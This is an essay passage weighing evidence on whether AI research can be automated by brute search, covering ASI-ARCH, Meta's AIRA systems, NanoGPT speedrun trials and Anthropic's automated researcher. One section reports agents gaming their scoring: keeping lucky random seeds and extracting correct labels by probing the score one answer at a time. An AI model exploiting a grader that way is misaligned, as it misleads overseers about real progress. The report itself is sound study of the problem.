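A design's score has three equal parts: its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's opinion of qualities such as novelty and elegance. The researchers then tested selected designs at larger sizes:

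| Weights | Training text | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters |
| 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | All beat DeltaNet, the best by 0.97 points |

The best-known claim about ASI-ARCH is that it revealed the first scaling law for scientific discovery. Xu and colleagues originally made this claim because the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. The current version of their paper describes only a nearly linear trend.

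A straight-line rise in the number of successful designs is weak evidence that the search was getting better. Of the 1,773 designs, 105 succeeded, or about 6%. If every new design has a 6% chance of success, the count will grow in a straight line even if the search learns nothing. A law relevant to the bitter lesson would have to show how the quality of the best design grows with computation. When a search picks the best of N independent candidates, that quality grows very slowly with N, even if the number of good designs rises steadily.

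An early criticism was that the winning designs may just have been lucky. The final test does not rule this out. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, mainly because it lost 6.6 points on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. If an improvement on DeltaNet can appear to make it worse, a gain of 0.97 points is not very convincing. All five designs beat DeltaNet, but an unlucky run of DeltaNet would have made all of them look good. The average gain was 0.77 points on benchmarks that had played a part in the search and 0.29 on new ones.

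The new designs also trained more slowly than DeltaNet, which processed 21% to 48% more text in the same time, and they needed 42% to 99% more memory. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, the comparison does not show whether the new designs would still perform better with equal training time.

The designs were also less original than the freedom of the search might suggest. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component. In the 105 best designs, it attributed 49% of the ideas to the human literature, 45% to earlier experiments and only 7% to the agent's own invention, compared with 10% for invention among all designs. The best designs mostly combined gating and convolutions, both of which people had used for years.

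Some of the lessons carried over to other human designs. The system summarised what the 105 architectures had in common and applied it to three other efficient architectures with 340 million weights. The selected variants improved on their originals by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

Xu and colleagues also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system in the style of AlphaEvolve. Both systems used the same language model and had 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced usable designs in 37% of its attempts, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve, and its best designs were better. This suggests that knowledge of the field and careful checking help an agent, but it doesn't show that agents do better than random choice or the older search programs.

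### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

Two systems from Meta allow a closer comparison with earlier searches. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats arranging known parts and writing new ones as separate tasks.

In AIRA-Compose, eleven agents had 24 hours to combine basic computational parts into networks with millions of weights. The researchers then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures in two families: AIRAformers, which are transformers, and AIRAhybrids, which mix transformer layers with Mamba layers.

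The researchers trained versions of the designs with 1 billion weights and compared them with Llama 3.2, a small human-designed transformer that Meta released in 2024. On language tasks, one AIRAformer was 2.4% more accurate than Llama 3.2 and one AIRAhybrid was 3.8% more accurate. The new designs also beat those from Composer, Meta's earlier search framework. This is the most direct evidence that agents can improve on an older architecture search, though the strength of that evidence depends on how much computation and tuning each search received.

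Pepe and colleagues also estimate that another AIRAformer improves with scale 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. If that held at much larger sizes, it would matter more than a few points of accuracy. But the largest AIRA designs have only 3 billion weights, and small differences in measured scaling become enormous when extrapolated, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs.

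AIRA-Design asked 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms for long texts, a task closer to inventing the transformer. Their designs came within 2.3% of the human record on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying texts, but did not reach either record.

The same project had agents write training scripts for Karpathy's task. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, beating the published record and every average in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison. This strengthens the case for agents that edit code. But each trial lasts a fixed time, so a faster chip gives a better score, and results from different laboratories are only roughly comparable.

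### Prior knowledge and small tests

Other systems divide the work differently between people, agents and conventional search. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), agents may propose new designs, refine old ones or remove parts, but people set the goal, the evaluator and the measure of success. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes agents that explore the data, propose whole networks and rewrite the best one as a series of replaceable stages, before a conventional search takes over. Like Centaur, this system uses a language model for ideas and a simpler program for systematic trials.

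Agents sometimes do just as well without a language model. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026) compares language-model agents with agents that follow fixed rules. Both kinds built networks from a short list of blocks for problems such as predicting the flow of a fluid. On one of the five problems, fitting a function made of separate pieces, the average error over three runs was 4.2% for the language-model agents and 4.1% for the rule-based ones. The language-model agents proposed more varied designs, but the variety did not lower their error on this problem.

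Language models clearly supply better candidates. In the Primer search, most random programs failed within minutes. In ASI-ARCH, 76% of the designs that reached training beat a respectable human baseline and passed the other filters, although the system had already discarded faulty ones. Knowledge of the literature therefore partly replaces the earlier practice of starting a search from copies of a transformer. It also lets an agent use components that nobody had listed in advance.

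In the earlier formula for the best of N candidates, an agent's prior knowledge raises the average from which the gain is measured. It may also reduce σ, the spread between candidates, if agents keep returning to familiar ideas such as gating. It does little to raise ρ, the correlation between a small test and the final result, unless the agent can predict which winners of small tests will fail at full size.

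The compute used to test each candidate has hardly grown since 2019. Each of ASI-ARCH's trials of a 20-million-weight model took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming six operations per weight per token. The average candidate in the 2019 Evolved Transformer search took about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to have many agents tune small models, then try the most promising ideas at larger and larger sizes. Chen and colleagues did much the same in the search that found Lion. ASI-ARCH also tested its designs in stages, but its largest training runs used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, roughly 1/54,000 of the compute estimated for Llama-3.1-70B.

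## Does the episode count against winning at AI research by brute search?

The record of architecture search is a good reason to doubt that anyone can win at AI research by brute search, which means trying a very large number of candidates with little judgement about which are worth testing. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that agents with good judgement will speed up research. Experiments with research agents in 2026 are mostly consistent with this. Agents did well where a program could score their work quickly, and better models achieved much more than weaker ones on similar hardware.

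### Two claims about automated research

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, come closest to claiming that brute search can win at AI research. They built a team of agents at Anthropic that they say "turns compute into alignment progress". They write that running thousands of such agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. They also write that "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity", where taste means the ability to tell which problems and experiments are promising. If they are right, progress on a problem depends mainly on how many agents and experiments a laboratory can pay for. But they make this claim only for problems where a program can score the result.

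Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to adopt loops like his autoresearch. "It's the final boss battle," he wrote, according to Fortune (2026). Extending this expectation to AI research in general requires a further premise, that much of AI research is essentially software engineering. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* presents this as a premise for readers to accept.

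The weaker claim is that AI speeds up research while a human or AI with judgement still decides what to test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI systems already automate a major part of AI research by writing the code. He concedes in a later reply in Import AI that there is little evidence of AI producing paradigm-shifting insights. Even if AI never produces them, he expects major changes, such as firms that move faster and need less labour. These changes could happen even if brute search fails.

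### Measured returns on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

In July 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the contest to compare agents with people, starting with the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants said six of their records, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 142 hours. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the work behind the other records, and estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This rate had stayed surprisingly steady since early 2025.

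METR then defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. If A(x) is the agent's gain in percent after spending x dollars, the horizon is the value of x at which

A(x) = x / 2,500

The agent is better value than the person only below this budget. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each, including the cost of GPUs, on improving a training speed record from March 2026. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their programs. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it 4% faster.

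The horizons depend heavily on what human progress really costs:

| Cost of a 1% gain by people | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate leaves out most of the published research that contestants drew on, so the true human cost is probably higher. The agents' set-up was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks a more efficient set-up would mainly have let the agents reach the same plateau for less money.

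METR explains the plateau by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, and then more money doesn't help because the rest hang higher. People continue to find improvements at about the same rate. The comparison also explains why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain, since the second copy reaches for the same apples. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same three settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth only 50% to 60% of the speedup.

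Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the closest thing to a real trial of brute search. The AI company let two agents carry out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. The agents competed in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The better agent reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

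The agents did this by tuning settings and combining methods, several of which human contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from focusing too much on one method.

Newer models did much better in a follow-up with no internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The runs started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

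Nearly all the models found the same ideas, none of them fundamentally new. They differed in how they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, even when their own bug had caused the failure. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests with different random seeds and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. The ranking hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, so the leaders' advantage didn't come only from running more experiments.

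More time did help Fable 5. It saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the next week or so. Its returns fell steeply, but it had not hit a plateau like the one METR found. This may be partly because Fable 5 started from a plain baseline, to which it could add methods it knew from the literature, whereas METR's agents started from a program that people had been improving for nearly two years. Fable 5's result also comes from a selected run, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

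Agents did worse in another test on the speedrun, NanoGPT-Bench, by the AI company Intology. They had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access and, according to Prime Intellect, recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months. Still, agents have improved quickly since *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), in which they struggled to reproduce known records even with a description of what had changed.

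### Anthropic's automated researcher

Wen and colleagues' agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

score = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

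If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. This is the best result so far for the strong claim, but the human baseline is weak because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring any number of times.

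When all nine agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, such as having the model train on its own labels. They improved much faster when each began with a different direction. So some of the diversity that was supposed to make taste unnecessary came from outside the agents.

The agents also learned to exploit the scoring. They trained models with many random seeds and kept the ones that scored best by chance. They recovered some of the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and each time they fixed the scoring, the agents found new ones. The researchers now think the main bottleneck is designing good tests rather than coming up with ideas.

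The best method also worked on two other datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. A second method worked on the mathematics but failed on the programming. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's own training system to try a method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.0. The method they chose had scored 0.78, which put it among the top methods but below the best. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the model, and think a better way of questioning it might have worked. This was only one trial, but gains from architecture search often failed to transfer in the same way.

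### Research without a score

Most research questions don't come with a program that scores the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to language models and a separate budget for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

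The agents reviewed the literature and handled all of the engineering, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. Yet the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the graders' own first ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

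Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the outcome. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but neither paper came close to succeeding.

Brute search could still work here if a program could recognise good research, because a laboratory could then run a thousand agents and keep the best paper. The agents had AI reviewers, and the one built into their own system never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the graders. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

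*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement separately from programming. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. There were eight research tasks, with 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. A model that needs half as much computation as the expert to reach the same score has a multiplier of 2.

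Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. So the models are getting much faster at reaching an expert's result, but are improving on that result more slowly.

TasteVal also shows that running many experiments can be a poor substitute for judgement. OpenAI's o1, an older model, mostly tried different settings for its first working solution. The experts matched its final score with about 7% of the computation.

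None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't prove that AI can't invent, although people sometimes cite such findings as proof. Forty hours on a single processor may be too little for anyone to invent much.

The tasks did have clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see the scores when they worked, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with people on equally unclear tasks.

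### The pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up research, models should be improving faster than before. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined this over eleven weeks, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

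Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The central estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

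METR's finding supports the weaker claim, but it provides little evidence about brute search, because faster progress could come from more experiments, better choices or less time spent programming. Anthropic's own account suggests that judgement still matters. In its essay on AI building itself, Anthropic writes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. According to The Decoder, the company also says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions. The two statements are compatible if most such decisions are small and the few that people still make matter most.

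### Why proofs are easier to search for

AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, the same year agents failed at Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended questions. One likely reason for the difference is that a program can check every step of a proof exactly and with little compute, if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. A proof that passes is correct no matter how many attempts failed before it, and its correctness does not depend on scale.

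If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and ten thousand make it almost certain. The failures waste computation but do no other harm.

Suppose that one research idea in a thousand is good, and that a small experiment approves every good idea along with 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, the experiment approves about 10 good ones and 500 bad ones. Testing more ideas produces more of both, so the share of approved ideas that are good stays at about 2%. Someone has to run larger tests to tell them apart, or have enough judgement to leave most of the bad ideas out of the search.

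Mathematics still requires judgement even when proofs can be checked exactly. A program that combined logical steps at random would almost never prove anything interesting, so the models still have to propose promising steps. People or other models also have to choose which statements are worth proving, and no proof checker can score that choice.

Brute search has much better prospects in the parts of AI research where, as in mathematics, results can be checked quickly. One example is speeding up kernels, as AlphaEvolve did. But METR notes that the value of a new training method for the largest models may become clear only after millions of dollars of computation.

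### What carries over from architecture search

The two main obstacles that architecture search faced remain: tests take a lot of compute, and their results may not transfer to larger models. Agents write experiments faster than people, but the training runs take as long as before. As with picking the best of N architectures, trying more ideas brings steeply falling returns unless the tests or the ideas also improve.

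Small tests can still lead to important discoveries. Muon, the optimizer used to train Kimi K2, began as a human invention for the NanoGPT speedrun. An idea with a large enough effect can show up in a noisy test and still hold in a bigger model. The thousands of small improvements that brute search produces are much harder to tell apart from noise.

Unlike architecture search, agents don't need a fixed list of parts to generate candidates. This freedom has brought less novelty than one might expect, since the agents in both of Prime Intellect's projects relied on methods close to published ones. But the freedom does let agents use a new human idea as soon as they read about it.

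Judgement is the more important difference. Zoph and Le's controller learned only from the scores of its own candidates and had to start again for each new problem. Language models bring knowledge from earlier research, and some can use the records of a failed run to work out what went wrong. In early trials, Wen and colleagues found this more useful than an evolutionary search that used only the final score, but they did not repeat the comparison at full scale.

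Agents can also learn to predict results, which would make their tests more useful because they could skip experiments with predictable outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the lowest error that random variation allows. The older search programs also tried to predict which candidates would do well, but they could not benefit from general progress in AI. A research agent improves with each new generation of language models, without anyone redesigning the search.

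### Will computation for experiments limit automated research?

Even agents with excellent judgement need computers to run their experiments. Suppose that agents do everything else a hundred times faster, but that experiments, which they can't speed up, take 30% of a project's time. The whole project then goes only

1 / (0.30 + 0.70 / 100) ≈ 3.3 times

as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the effect of speeding up only part of a task. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a related argument about programming: a laboratory can write many times more code without its research going anywhere near that much faster. Some of his colleagues disagree.

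Adding more processors only partly solves this, because researchers learn from one experiment before they design the next. A larger cluster allows more experiments in each round but doesn't shorten a two-hour training run. Wen and colleagues' nine agents worked for about 89 hours each, or about 800 hours in total. If a thousand agents had split those 800 hours equally, each would have had 48 minutes, while a single training run in that project could take nearly two hours. Compressing months of research into hours would therefore leave the agents very few rounds to learn from their results.

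Better judgement can make up for some of the missing computation. A researcher with a TasteVal multiplier of 2 gets as much from one hour of experiments as the expert does from two. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%, though the confidence interval for the multiplier includes no improvement. They also put their three-month doubling time for taste into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress. This raised from 51% to 88% the probability that improving research taste alone could sustain an ever-faster acceleration. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste would grow as fast in frontier research as it did on eight small tasks.

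The NanoGPT speedrun is also some evidence that computation doesn't tightly limit progress in AI research. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all of their records. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. But their model is tiny, and the same may not be true of research on models that take months to train.

Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, ask how much AI progress would speed up if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They argue that existing answers rest on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. One useful experiment would be to give the same agents different amounts of computation for their tests, then try their discoveries on a much larger model.
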